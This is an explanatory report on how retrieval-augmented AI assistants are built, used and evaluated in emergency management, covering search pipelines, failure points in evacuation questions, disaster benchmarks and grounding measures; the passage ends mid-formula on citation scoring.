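# Retrieval-Augmented AI Assistants in Emergency Management: Evaluations, Failures and Human Oversight

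## What are these assistants, and what are they asked to do in an emergency?

A retrieval-augmented assistant uses a language model, a type of AI that generates text, to answer questions from passages or live data that software fetches for each one. Emergency agencies, aid organisations and residents now use these assistants to find a rule in a long plan, summarise a day of incoming reports, or learn whether a fire threatens their street. A language model on its own answers from training data that stop at a certain date, so retrieval is meant to supply newer information, such as an evacuation order issued twenty minutes ago.

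### How emergency management is organised

US practitioners divide emergency management into four phases: mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025, *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*). Mitigation reduces a hazard in advance, for instance by clearing brush or raising houses above flood level. Preparedness covers plans, training and exercises. Response covers warnings, evacuation, rescue and shelter in the first hours and days. Recovery, which can take years, covers debris removal, housing and claims for aid.

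The emergency operations plan is the central document of preparedness. The plan for Clackamas County, Oregon, sets out lines of authority and the responsibilities of each county department. The county updates it every four years, and the current version took effect on 19 March 2026. Readers can use such a plan to find out who orders an evacuation, but not whether an order is currently in force.

At the scene of a disaster, an incident commander directs the work under the Incident Command System, a standard US hierarchy with separate staff for operations, planning, logistics and finance. The commander's team writes an action plan for each operational period, a fixed stretch of work that often lasts twelve hours. Away from the scene, officials from several agencies meet in an emergency operations centre to pool information and find resources. During Winter Storm Fern, staff from several state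 departments processed incoming data and allocated supplies at Tennessee's centre (Coil, 2026, *State officials forecast future of data, A.I. in aiding in disaster responses*). These centres regularly issue situation reports, which summarise what has happened, what people need and what the agencies are doing about it.

More than half of local US emergency management agencies have one full-time employee or fewer, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff, according to figures cited in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026). One official interviewed for the paper works in a city with more than 100 plans. Another complained of having to flip through a 120-page plan during an incident.

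### From document to answer

That 120-page plan is a good object on which to show how retrieval works. Engineers call the whole sequence of steps a pipeline.

Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text and cuts it into passages, usually one or a few paragraphs long. If a cut separates a table of shelter capacities from the column of shelter names, neither half is much use. A second program, an embedding model, then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The vectors go into a database.

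When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector as well, and the database looks for the passages closest to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question vector $q$ and a passage vector $p$:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 usually means the texts are barely related. Vectors capture general meaning well but are poor at matching exact strings, such as a road name or a zone number, so many systems also run an ordinary keyword search. The combined search may return several dozen passages. A reranker, a slower model that processes the question and one passage together, scores each passage, and the software keeps the highest-scoring few.

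The software then gives the language model the remaining passages, the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages. The model generates the answer, often with a citation or link for each statement. A link lets the reader check the source, but the source may not support the statement. Grounding is the degree to which the sources support an answer, and a hallucination is a statement that neither the sources nor the facts support.

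An agency could instead fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the agency's own documents. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025) points out that retrieval needs less of the agency's own data than fine-tuning does and lets the model use information newer than its training data. It adds that retrieval should reduce hallucinations. *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities* (Pierluigi, de France and Weiss) argues that retrieval alone does not make an answer accurate, or appropriate to a sensitive situation. This is the safer starting assumption, because every step described above can fail without any visible sign.

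### Live data and agents

Stored passages suit facts that change slowly. For facts that change quickly, an assistant needs a live data call, in which the software queries another system, such as a weather service's alert feed or a shelter register, and adds the reply to the model's input as it would a stored passage. In simple assistants, the developer decides in advance which calls to make.

In an agent, the model makes that choice. It receives a description of each available tool and generates a structured request, such as "active alerts" plus a pair of coordinates. The surrounding software runs the request and returns the result, and the model then generates another request or the final answer. Barr and colleagues discuss the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to databases, sensors and map systems, and sketch an agent system that would help deliver drinking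 water where it is needed after an earthquake. Some research prototypes already combine document search with tools, including SafeMate, for the general public, and WildfireGPT, for questions about wildfire risk.

Agents can reach far more information than a fixed pipeline, but they also introduce a new kind of mistake. An agent that requests alerts using the wrong coordinates, for example, will get an accurate list for the wrong place.

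### Who asks, and for what

Members of the public ask short questions in their own words, probably on a phone and possibly only once in their lives. They might ask whether the fire is near them, what to pack, where the shelter is, or whether they can bring the dog. One deployed example is Ask CAL FIRE, the chatbot of California's wildfire agency. In humanitarian aid, the International Rescue Committee's Signpost has built language models into its information service. Many public chatbots use no generative AI. Pierluigi and colleagues describe two that follow decision trees: Clara, the American Red Cross chatbot, and the SOLIS bot, which the aid group Solidarités International runs in Lebanon. Staff wrote and approved every message in the SOLIS bot. Chatbots of this kind can't help a user whose problem fits no branch of the tree.

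Responders in the field want a single procedure or fact quickly, often over a bad connection. The evidence is thinnest for this use because most descriptions come from sellers. Carahsoft's *Learn How AI Can Support Your Agency's Work* advertises EM1, an assistant for fire services and police that searches an agency's own procedures and general doctrine. In SustainabilityHQ's *Agentic AI Aims to Cut Down Emergency Response Time When Disasters Strike*, the contractor Leidos promotes agents that pass information from 911 operators to the incident commander and propose actions for staff to approve or change. Neither account documents a deployment.

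Elrha's *AI-powered knowledge Chatbot (Norwegian Refugee Council)* (2025) describes the closest thing to a documented pilot, which comes from aid work. The council's programme staff kept asking for easier ways to find policies, such as those on cash assistance, so its AI team built a prototype in three months. It uses a small Llama model that might eventually run on a local server where connections are poor. Elrha describes the model as "trained" on internal documents, but the links to sources in every answer suggest retrieval. In June 2025 the prototype was about to go to its first test users.

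Officials in an operations centre ask assistants to pull together information from many sources. The software firm Juvare has added an assistant called JAI to WebEOC, its incident-management system. Juvare's *Introducing Jay, the AI Assistant for Emergency Response* gives two typical requests: a summary of the damage to all facilities, and a twelve-hour digest of road closures, power cuts and resource requests for the situation report. Harnett County in North Carolina uses Juvare's AI. Juvare, which sells the product, says it cut a search of training records there from hours to 30 seconds, but that was office work rather than decision-making under threat. One expert suggested a more ambitious use to Greenberg and Anderson, which was to give an AI tool the plan and the latest situation report and ask it, "What are the critical tasks and actions for me today?" The answer would be a judgement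 about priorities, which is much harder to check than a digest.

Greenberg and Anderson found that some officials in their study, or their staff, were using language models through personal accounts rather than waiting for their agency to buy anything. Those who did so said they entered only public information because they did not fully understand how the companies store their data.

### What practitioners say they need

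The fullest US account of what practitioners want comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research laboratory working for the Department of Homeland Security. In spring 2025 it held exercises in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle with emergency managers, fire and police officers, hospital and utility staff, and others. Betzsold and colleagues report that the groups identified their worst current problems and designed 13 hypothetical tools to solve them. One would draft public alerts from live monitoring data for an official to approve. Another would rearrange an agency's website during an emergency so that, for example, a boil-water notice appeared first.

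In the project's December 2025 summary report, Barr and colleagues identify the main request from the exercises and earlier consultations as a single shared picture of the incident that combines live data feeds, maps and AI, and is open to every local and state government. At present, information is split between separate systems, so some people lack information that others have. Some information is only on paper and sticky notes or shared in conversation, so no retrieval step can find it.

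Practitioners want AI to support human decisions, not replace them. Participants in one set of tabletop exercises suggested treating it as an "intern" whose work somebody reviews before anyone acts on it. Practitioners also worried about overreliance, partly because the technology may stop working when conditions are worst. Barr and colleagues cite a federal finding that backup generators fail 15% more often after a day of continuous running. In the 2025 exercises, the most common deal-breaker was staff not knowing how to use the tool. Participants thought people would hesitate when using anything they opened only during disasters, so they preferred tools that are part of their daily work. The laboratory's researchers also recommend that an assistant stop and tell the user when it lacks good enough data to answer.

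This evidence is limited. The laboratory recruited largely from its own network, and the 2025 exercises dealt with mitigation, the least hurried of the four phases. Participants were also describing imaginary tools, which is weak evidence of how they would use real ones. Still, Greenberg and Anderson reached a similar result with a different approach, using workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations. Officials named situational awareness, an accurate and current grasp of what is going on, as their hardest task, and participants saw the most promise for AI there.

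Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) reports that RAND, a research organisation, counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies with possible uses in emergency management, most heavily concentrated in response. According to RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, agencies have little standardised information about how these products perform in the agencies' actual work. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins of the International Association of Emergency Managers told Daftari (2026), in *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response*, that vendors' demonstrations often rely on "controlled scenarios and clean data".

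### "Do I have to leave my house?"

Suppose a wildfire is moving towards a town in California. At 2.40 pm the sheriff orders everyone out of zone 14-B. At 3 pm a resident of that zone asks an assistant, "Do I have to leave my house?" The assistant should answer yes and tell the resident to leave now by the road that is still open. The question contains no address, so the assistant has to ask for one or take the location from the phone. After that, things can go wrong at five points.

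1. *The source lacks the fact.* The order is in the sheriff's feed, and the assistant searches only the fire agency's website. Or the website still shows the morning's map, on which 14-B is clear. An answer that faithfully repeats that map is a stale answer: fully grounded, and wrong. The news outlet CalMatters found both forms in Ask CAL FIRE, which could not report evacuation orders and gave a containment figure six days old. No improvement to the search or the model repairs this.

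2. *The search misses it.* The order is in the collection or the feed, but it never reaches the model. This is a retrieval error. The order speaks of "Zone 14-B" and the resident of "my house", so a general page about leaving home in a wildfire may well score higher. A bad cut between passages, a reranker that drops the right candidate or an agent's request with the wrong coordinates has the same effect. The model may then reply that it has no information, or it may fill the gap with a hallucination.

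3. *The model misreads it.* The right passage is there and the generated sentence gets it wrong. The order covers homes north of the highway, and the answer puts them south of it. Models can also blend sources: the Norwegian Refugee Council's team warned that its prototype might merge two documents on different subjects into one inaccurate response.

4. *The answer omits it.* "The sheriff has issued an evacuation order for Zone 14-B" is correct, and it leaves out that the resident lives in 14-B and that the main road is closed. An omission is a missing fact or step that the user needs. A check of grounding will pass this answer, because such a check examines only the sentences that are there.

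5. *The user misunderstands it.* In California an evacuation *order* means leave now, while an evacuation *warning* means get ready, and go early if you need extra time. In a weather forecast, though, a warning means that the hazard is imminent or already under way. A resident who mixes up the two systems can read a correct answer the wrong way. Participants in the Seattle exercise noticed that officials often take for common knowledge what the public has never heard. Officials have their own version of the problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

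Small failure rates add up along such a chain. If each of the five steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the resident would be correctly informed about 77% of the time.

An assistant can make two kinds of mistake about danger, with different consequences. A false alarm signals danger when no official alert is active, and may lead a family to evacuate unnecessarily. False reassurance states or implies that there is no danger while an official alert is active. Even a literally true statement can have this effect. If an assistant's search fails and it reports, "I found no evacuation orders for your area," the resident of 14-B will probably read that as permission to stay.

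## Which evaluations exist, and what does each one measure?

Few evaluations cover the whole process from an official source to a resident's understanding. Some researchers test only the search. Others give a model the right passage and test only how it uses it. A few score a complete system, or let experts use one and ask for their opinion. The same percentage can mean different things depending on which part of the process was tested.

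Rajat Rawat's *DisasterQA* (2024) is the forerunner of the current benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. In *DisastQA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe it as small, restricted to multiple choice, and lacking any control over the quality of the evidence. They built a larger benchmark to fill those gaps. Other groups have written narrower tests for grounding, weather alerts in replay, breaking an emergency into tasks (RAPTOR-AI), and images alongside text (CrisiSense-RAG).

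### Search on its own

DisastIR, which Kai Yin and colleagues published in 2025, is a benchmark for search. It pairs short queries, such as "flood evacuation route", with passages graded from 0 to 3 for relevance. A search model scores well if it ranks the highest-graded passages first. No language model writes an answer, so a low score can only come from the search.

The queries fall into six kinds: two forms of question answering, Twitter posts, fact-checking, finding text that follows logically from a statement, and finding text with the same meaning. In *DMRETRIEVER* (Yin, Dong and colleagues, 2025), none of 30 general-purpose search models came first on all six. The open embedding model bge-large-en-v1.5, for example, scored 56.8 on one of the question-answering tasks but 32.2 on Twitter posts, so an agency that picked it for searching manuals would have a poor tool for searching pleas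 for help.

DMRetriever is the same group's remedy, a family of six embedding models made for disaster work. The smallest has 33 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest has 7.6 billion. To get training data, the group collected PDF documents about disasters from the web, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write queries and matching passages. Training then moved each query's vector towards the vector of its matching passage and away from those of near misses. A passage $p_k$ could serve as a near miss for a query $q$ with the correct passage $p^+$ only if

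$$\text{sim}(q,p_k)<\alpha\cdot\text{sim}(q,p^+)$$

where sim is the similarity between two vectors. A low $\alpha$ admits only passages that are clearly less similar to the query than the right one. For the three smallest models, the group raised $\alpha$ in steps from 0.65 to 0.85, so that the near misses became harder to tell apart as training went on.

The 109-million-parameter version averaged 60.0 across the six kinds of search, compared with 53.5 for the best competing model of that size or smaller. The 335-million-parameter version averaged 62.9, compared with 55.8. Yin and colleagues report the best result on every kind of search at every size. The smallest models matter most for responders because they could run on a device in the field.

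DisastIR somewhat favours DMRetriever, though, because the group took its validation data from DisastIR, used DisastIR's results to choose the search models that cleaned its training data, and modelled its method of generating that data partly on DisastIR's. A county's own plans and shelter lists might look quite different from DisastIR's passages. The average score also gives the two linguistic tasks a third of the weight, although few officials would ever run such a search. Because the collection of passages is fixed, a search model gets full marks for finding a passage that is now out of date.

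### Answering with the evidence supplied

DisastQA tests question answering, the step after retrieval. It has 2,000 multiple-choice and 1,000 open questions, spread evenly over eight types of disaster. Chen and colleagues took queries and top-graded passages from DisastIR, and a language model turned each pair into a question. For the multiple-choice questions, it also drafted one correct option and three wrong ones. Researchers with a background in disaster work then revised the drafts. They changed about 35% of the multiple-choice questions and 45% of the wrong options, many of which were too easy to rule out. For the open questions, they wrote or rewrote the reference answers.

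The subject matter is broader than "disaster response" suggests. Examples in the paper concern what building owners must do after discovering dangerous cladding, the causes of acid rain, a vaccine for farmed shrimp, and a model for predicting the spread of volcanic ash. These are reasonable questions for someone reading up on a hazard, but they have little in common with a resident's question about whether they have to leave their house.

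Every model answered under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, it received only the question and had to rely on its training. In the perfect-evidence condition, it also received the passage the question was based on. In the noisy condition, it received that passage and four others, in random order. Where the collection allowed, one extra passage had the top relevance grade, one a medium grade, one a low grade and one no relevance. The model also had to name the passage it used.

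The multiple-choice score is the share of correct options. The table gives the results, in percent, for five of the 20 models. Coverage, the score for open questions, is explained below the table.

| Model | Multiple choice: closed-book | Noisy | Perfect | Coverage: closed-book | Noisy | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.14 | 96.70 | 99.65 | 87.1 | 93.5 | 94.6 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 92.19 | 95.35 | 96.70 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
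| GPT-4o | 91.05 | 96.25 | 99.35 | 83.7 | 89.8 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 88.65 | 96.25 | 99.65 | 79.1 | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 80.25 | 89.75 | 98.05 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 89.7 |

#### How keypoint coverage works

A multiple-choice score can't show whether an answer leaves something out. For the open questions, the researchers therefore broke the reference answer into keypoints, the smallest separate facts that a correct answer needs. A reference answer has about 4.4 of them on average. If $K$ is the set of keypoints and $a$ is the model's answer, then

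$$\text{Coverage}(a)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\mathbb{I}(k\in a)$$

The term $\mathbb{I}(k\in a)$ is 1 if the answer contains the keypoint in any wording, and 0 otherwise. One of the paper's examples is a question about the effects of a hurricane. The reference answer has three keypoints: flooding in coastal towns, power cuts for 200,000 households, and road closures. An answer that mentions only the flooding scores 1/3, regardless of how well it is written.

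People did this marking by hand for 200 of the 1,000 open questions, 25 from each type of disaster. All 20 models answered these questions under all three conditions, giving 12,000 answers. The hand marking makes coverage the most useful measure in the benchmark. Standard automatic scores, which count overlapping words, would have ranked the models differently. On ROUGE-L, one of these scores, Gemma-7B ranked first of the 20 models when given perfect evidence, but its coverage was among the lowest.

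Coverage has two weaknesses as a safety measure. It weights every keypoint equally, so in an answer about a wildfire, the number of acres burned would count as much as the evacuation order. It also doesn't penalize false additions, so an answer with all the required facts and an invented shelter address would score 100%. Length limits that vary with the difficulty of the question stop a model from raising its score with very long answers, but they don't stop it from adding a false sentence.

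#### Does noise cause a sharp drop?

The table shows no clear sharp drop for the best models, although the paper's abstract states that performance "degrades sharply under realistic noise". GPT-5.2 lost about three percentage points on multiple choice and 1.1 points of coverage when the four extra passages were added. Gemini-3 Pro lost 1.35 points on multiple choice and 5 points of coverage. The largest multiple-choice drop among all 20 models was 8.3 points, for Gemma-7B. Every model still scored higher on multiple choice with noisy evidence than with none.

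The word "sharply" is easier to defend if one counts mistakes. GPT-5.2 got 7 of the 2,000 multiple-choice questions wrong with perfect evidence and 66 wrong with noise, more than nine times as many. Counting mistakes is more relevant for an assistant that answers thousands of residents. But 66 mistakes is still an error rate of only 3.3%, and the same model got about 137 wrong without any evidence.

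DisastQA offers no solid evidence that noisy retrieval is worse than no retrieval. Only two models had lower coverage with noisy evidence than with no evidence, and both results are doubtful because they conflict with the paper's own breakdown by difficulty. Gemma-7B's overall coverage fell from 72.9% with no evidence to 69.7% with noisy evidence, but the breakdown puts its coverage with noise between 77% and 86% at all four difficulty levels, and those figures cannot average 69.7%. Gemini-1.5 Pro, an older Google model, has a similar but smaller discrepancy. Its overall coverage fell from 84.5% to 84.0% with noise, while the breakdown shows about 88% or more at every level except the hardest.

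Small differences in coverage should also be treated with caution because they rest on 200 hand-marked questions. On the easiest questions, GPT-5.2's coverage was higher with noise (94.7%) than with perfect evidence (89.2%), which is most likely chance. On the hardest, those with eight or more keypoints, Gemini-3 Pro's coverage fell from 100% to 75% with noise. That drop could be important if it held up, since officials most want help with long and complicated questions. But only 26 of the 1,000 open questions have that many keypoints, so the hand-marked sample includes at most 26 of them.

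#### What the noisy condition leaves out

DisastQA's noisy condition always contains the right passage, so the benchmark never tests what a model does after a failed search. Each multiple-choice question also has a correct option, so a model never gets credit for replying that it lacks the information, even though the Pacific Northwest laboratory's researchers recommend that reply.

The noise is also milder than the paper's description of conflicting information suggests. Chen and colleagues chose the extra passages by relevance, without ensuring that they contradict the correct one. A harder test would give the model a morning evacuation map and a conflicting afternoon order for zone 14-B, and score it on whether it used the later one.

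#### How much room the benchmark has left

OpenAI and Google have both released newer models than the ones in the table, so the scores describe only one generation. Multiple-choice scores also have little room to improve. With perfect evidence, 18 of the 20 models scored between 96.7% and 99.65%. On a sample of 1,000 questions, human experts who worked out their own answers agreed with the answer key 95.4% of the time. Further gains are hard to interpret once models agree with the key more often than experts do.

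This also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that general benchmarks are a poor guide to how models perform on disaster questions. The researchers compared how models ranked on DisastQA, when given perfect evidence, and on part of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. Gemini-3 Pro came second on MMLU-Pro and eighteenth on DisastQA, but its DisastQA score was only three points below the leader's. Nearly all the models answered nearly every DisastQA question correctly, so a few questions can change the whole ranking.

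The result for Qwen-3-8B, which is small enough to run on local hardware, may be more useful to agencies. With perfect evidence, it equalled GPT-5.2 on multiple choice and came within a point of it on coverage. Without evidence, it was 4.5 points behind on multiple choice and 8 points behind on coverage. A small model thus seems to depend more on good retrieval than a larger one does, which is relevant to projects like the Norwegian Refugee Council's prototype.

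### Whole systems

#### Ambulance exams

EMSQA covers both retrieval and question answering in emergency medical services, a field close to emergency management. In *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering*, Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2025) collected 24,300 multiple-choice questions from practice tests for US ambulance crews. The questions cover ten subjects and four levels of certification, from emergency medical responder, the most basic, to paramedic. For retrieval, the group assembled nearly 40,000 sections of textbooks, guidelines and lecture transcripts, and four million anonymised records of real ambulance calls.

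Their system first predicts the subject and the certification level of a question. It then restricts the search to that subject and includes both labels in the instructions to the model. The main comparison used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 3,721 public test questions:

- With step-by-step reasoning and no retrieval, it got 72.4% right.
- With an ordinary search of all the texts and records, it got 78.1%.
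- With the subject-specific search and the predicted labels, it got 81.0%.
- With labels supplied by people in place of the predicted ones, it got 82.2%.

Retrieval clearly helped this model, but using a stronger model helped more. OpenAI's o3 got 92.4% on the same questions without retrieval. Ge and colleagues did not run o3 with retrieval, so it is unknown how much the best models would gain from it.

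The group also ran its systems through a commercial simulation of the certification exam. The simulation adjusts the difficulty of its questions to the previous answers, and the pass mark is 950 on a scale from 100 to 1,500. Systems built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B passed at all four levels. Without retrieval or special instructions, the model also passed all four, scoring from 1,140 to 1,280. Retrieval raised the score at the most basic level from 1,207 to 1,350. At paramedic level, the two retrieval versions scored 1,228 and 1,276, below the model's 1,292 with the expert instructions alone. Each result appears to come from a single sitting, so these differences may be due to chance.

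Retrieval also made the model slower. Qwen3-32B alone finished each exam in under half an hour, while the retrieval versions took 75 to 125 minutes to answer 80 to 150 questions. That was within the exam's limit of two and a half hours, but a wait of about a minute per answer could be a serious drawback in an ambulance.

#### Where the ambulance system went wrong

EMSQA is useful for another reason: its creators looked into the causes of the errors. The best version of the small model, the one with labels supplied by people, got 661 public test questions wrong. The researchers drew 50 of these at random and read the question, the retrieved text and the model's reasoning. They sorted the errors as follows:

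| Cause | Share | Likely count |
|---|---|---|
| The text was relevant and the model used it, but reasoned wrongly | 42.4% | 25 |
| The search found nothing relevant | 20.3% | 12 |
| Relevant text was there, but the model used something else | 20.3% | 12 |
| The model misread the question | 15.3% | 9 |
| The model rejected all the options and gave no answer | 1.7% | 1 |

The shares can't come from 50 errors with one cause each, because every share would then be a multiple of 2%. They fit counts of 25, 12, 12, 9 and 1, which add up to 59. Either the researchers read 59 errors or they gave some of the 50 more than one cause. The paper has no explanation. The ranking of the causes is probably sound, but the sample is too small to justify reporting the shares to a decimal place.

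In nearly two thirds of the cases, the search succeeded but the model still answered incorrectly. In one case, the question was about the age cutoff for using an automated defibrillator on a patient, and the correct option was one year. The model misread it as being about the minimum age of the rescuer and chose 18. Better retrieval would not have prevented this error. However, these proportions are for a small model with four billion parameters. A stronger model would presumably make fewer reasoning errors, so failed searches would account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

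Those failed searches were not rare. In a separate check, the group had a language model judge the sections that the search returned for 100 questions. With the ordinary search, the top result was relevant for 44% of the questions, and at least one of the first ten results supported the answer fully or in part for 67%. The system passes 32 sections to the model, so the supporting text may still be among the later ones. Even so, this differs greatly from DisastQA's noisy condition, in which one of the five passages is always the right one.

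EMSQA is still an exam, in which each patient is presented only as a short written description. The researchers removed questions that depended on pictures or tables. One emergency medical technician checked a sample of 100 questions and found all the answers clinically correct. This is reassuring about the answer key, but it doesn't show whether a crew would be better off with the system in the vehicle.

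#### Advice for the public

*SafeMate* (Jiao, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant closer to what a resident might use. The assistant searches guidance from US agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and can call tools such as maps and weather services. The paper compares it with GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5, both without retrieval, on 100 questions about preparedness. GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 to 5 for correctness, groundedness, completeness, relevance and fluency.

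SafeMate scored 4.74 for correctness and GPT-4o scored 4.73, a difference of one point in total over 100 answers. For completeness, the scores were 4.38 and 4.36. SafeMate's only clear advantage was in groundedness, where it scored 4.12 against 2.80. Groundedness here means support from "retrieved or provided evidence", and GPT-4o had no retrieved evidence, so it was almost certain to score lower. SafeMate also runs on a different model, o3-mini, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the documents from that of the model.

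The test suggests that general preparedness advice was already easy for a good model in 2025. Retrieval would matter more for local or recent facts, which were not the focus of the 100 questions. The paper's case study also suggests a need for such facts. A user writes that a chemical spill has happened nearby and asks whether to stay indoors and seal the windows. SafeMate uses a FEMA guide to explain how to shelter in place and advises following the local authorities. This is sensible, but the user still doesn't know what the authorities have ordered. Jiao and colleagues leave testing with real users, in drills or in the field, to future work.

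#### Replies to requests for help

*Dynamic Fusion of Large Language Models for Crisis Communication*, by Song, Anik and colleagues, compares three ways of replying to real Twitter posts from Hurricane Irma in 2017 in which people expressed a need. The paper comes from ISCRAM, an academic conference on information systems for crises. Three small open models replied from instructions alone, with passages from two FEMA guides to disaster aid, and by "dynamic fusion", in which a model receives both earlier replies with their scores and picks the better one or merges them.

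They combined four marks into an overall score:

$$Q=0.4\,S_{\text{pro}}+0.4\,S_{\text{act}}+0.1\,S_{\text{emp}}+0.1\,S_{\text{rel}}$$

The four criteria are professionalism, actionability (whether the reply gives steps that someone can follow), empathy and relevance. Retrieval raised the Llama model's overall score from 0.55 to 0.70, barely changed the Mistral model's (0.78 to 0.79), and lowered the Qwen model's from 0.84 to 0.72. Qwen's replies became less professional and less actionable once it had the guides. Retrieval therefore does not reliably improve every model, at least by this measure.

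Dynamic fusion scored highest with all three models, at 0.81 to 0.85. It had an unfair advantage, since the model that merged the replies had access to their scores on the same criteria.

The bigger problem is that none of the four marks measures whether a reply is true. Professionalism comes closest, since a reply gets full marks if it names specific organisations and gives real contact details, such as a telephone number. A language model awards the mark, and Song and colleagues found substantial agreement between its marks and human ones on 100 replies. But they don't describe anyone calling the number or checking whether the organisation was helping in that county that week, so a reply with a dead number could score very well.

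Sorting such posts is a separate task from answering them, and researchers have worked on it for longer. Texas A&M Stories' *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a tool that labels posts by type of event and type of need. Three of its developers, Bo Li, Ali Mostafavi and Kai Yin, also worked on DisastQA. The team plans to turn the tool into an agent that emergency staff can talk to. In November 2026 the tool was still in development, and nobody had used it in an active disaster.

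### Expert case studies

WildfireGPT's evaluation favors realism over scale. In *A RAG-Based Multi-Agent LLM System for Natural Hazard Resilience and Adaptation*, Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that people rarely know how to put a real problem into a single clear question, so their system begins with an interview. One agent asks about the user's job, location, concerns and time frame. A second proposes a plan of analysis for the user to correct, and a third carries it out using fire records, fire-weather projections, census data and scientific abstracts.

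Experts from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used the system in ten case studies during one-hour structured interviews. They brought questions from their own projects or played someone they knew from their work in a region. The cases include a planner in Mora County, New Mexico, who needs the likelihood of fires over the next 15 years, and an analyst in Denver assessing risks to energy infrastructure. The experts judged whether the responses were relevant, followed from the evidence and were easy to understand. The researchers also tested whether a language model could do some of this judging.

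Xie and colleagues gave 20 prompts from the case studies to two other tools: ChatClimate, which draws on the reports of the UN's climate panel, and Perplexity, a commercial search assistant. They report that WildfireGPT did significantly better. Part of the test was whether each tool could retrieve and interpret wildfire data for a specific place. WildfireGPT had direct access to such data, and ChatClimate's reports were never meant to provide it, so the comparison is good evidence that local data matter but weaker evidence for WildfireGPT's three-agent design.

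Expert sessions can reveal problems that an answer key can't, such as a recommendation that is correct but useless to a county with no budget for it. Ten sessions are too few to estimate an error rate, however. Most of the cases also look years or decades ahead, and even the public safety manager in the mountains of New Mexico is planning for the one to ten years after a fire. An hour of conversation is reasonable for that work but would be far too long for an incident commander.

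### The tests side by side

In all of these tests, the correct answer stays the same throughout. None has a deadline comparable to that of an evacuation, and only the WildfireGPT sessions involve a person using the system.

| Test | Size | Task | Judge | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisastIR, as used by Yin and colleagues for DMRetriever | Six kinds of search; 30 general-purpose models in an earlier comparison | Rank passages for a query | Relevance grades from 0 to 3 | The answer itself; whether a passage is still current |
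| DisastQA, by Chen and colleagues | 2,000 multiple-choice and 1,000 open questions; 20 models | Answer with no, noisy or perfect evidence | Answer key; people for 200 open questions per model | Failed searches; false additions; languages other than English |
| EMSQA, by Ge and colleagues | 24,300 multiple-choice questions, of which 9,390 are for testing | Search medical texts and records, then pick an option | Answer key; exam simulator | Real patients; images; use by a crew |
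| SafeMate, by Jiao and colleagues | 100 questions | Give the public advice on preparedness | GPT-4 | Rivals with retrieval; real users |
| Hurricane Irma replies, by Song and colleagues | Posts from one hurricane; three small models | Reply to a request for help | Language model, with a human check of 100 replies; automatic scores for empathy and relevance | Whether the reply is true; other disasters |
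| WildfireGPT, by Xie and colleagues | Ten case studies; 20 prompts for the comparison | Advise on long-term wildfire risk | Argonne experts; a language model on trial | Decisions during a fire; error rates |

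## Do the answers stay with what the source documents say?

Researchers use grounding measures to catch the false additions that keypoint coverage misses. These measures compare an answer with the passages the assistant received, so they need no answer key and work for questions nobody anticipated.

### Five claims from a flood plan

To score an answer, a person or a language model first splits it into claims, each of which makes a single statement. "The shelter is at the high school and accepts pets" becomes two claims, since one half could be right and the other wrong. A judge, again a person or a model, then compares each claim with the retrieved passages and decides whether they support it. The score, which many researchers call faithfulness, is a simple share:

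$$\text{Grounding}=\frac{\text{claims that the passages support}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

Suppose a river is rising and a resident asks an AI assistant where to go. The assistant searches the county's flood plan and gives an answer that makes five claims.

| Claim | In the plan? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The shelter is at the high school | Yes | Yes |
| The shelter accepts pets | Yes | Yes |
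| People must bring their own medicines | Yes | Yes |
| Mill Road stays above the water | Yes | No |
| A bus leaves the library every half hour | No | No |

The plan supports four of the five claims, so grounding is 80%. But the plan is wrong about Mill Road because of a misread survey. That road is the first to flood, so only three of the five claims (60%) are true. The answer is also incomplete. Suppose the resident needs six facts: where the shelter is, whether it takes pets, what to bring, which road is safe, that the siren means leave immediately, and whom to call for a lift. The answer supplies only the first three, so its completeness is 50%.

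Raising one of these scores can leave another unchanged or lower it. If the model leaves out the invented bus, grounding rises to 100%, but half of the facts are still missing and people who follow the answer would still take Mill Road. If the model instead keeps the bus and adds the correct telephone number for a lift, which comes from its training data rather than the plan, completeness rises to 67% and grounding falls to 67%.

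Checking the answer against an answer key may not catch the wrong road either. If someone wrote the key from the flood plan, much as Chen and colleagues wrote DisastQA's key from its passages, it would list Mill Road as the safe route, and the most dangerous claim in the answer would be marked correct. If the plan was outdated, an outdated answer would be marked correct too.

### Does the link lead to the evidence?

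A grounding score is based on comparing the answer with everything the assistant retrieved, but a reader in a hurry is unlikely to open more than one link. Researchers therefore score citations separately, asking whether each cited passage supports its sentence (precision) and whether each sentence has a citation that supports it (recall).

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running test programme of the US standards agency NIST, has clear rules for this. As Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, explain, a citation gets 1 point if the passage supports the whole sentence, 0.5 if it supports part of it, and 0 if it supports none. If $s_i$ is the number of points for sentence $i$, then

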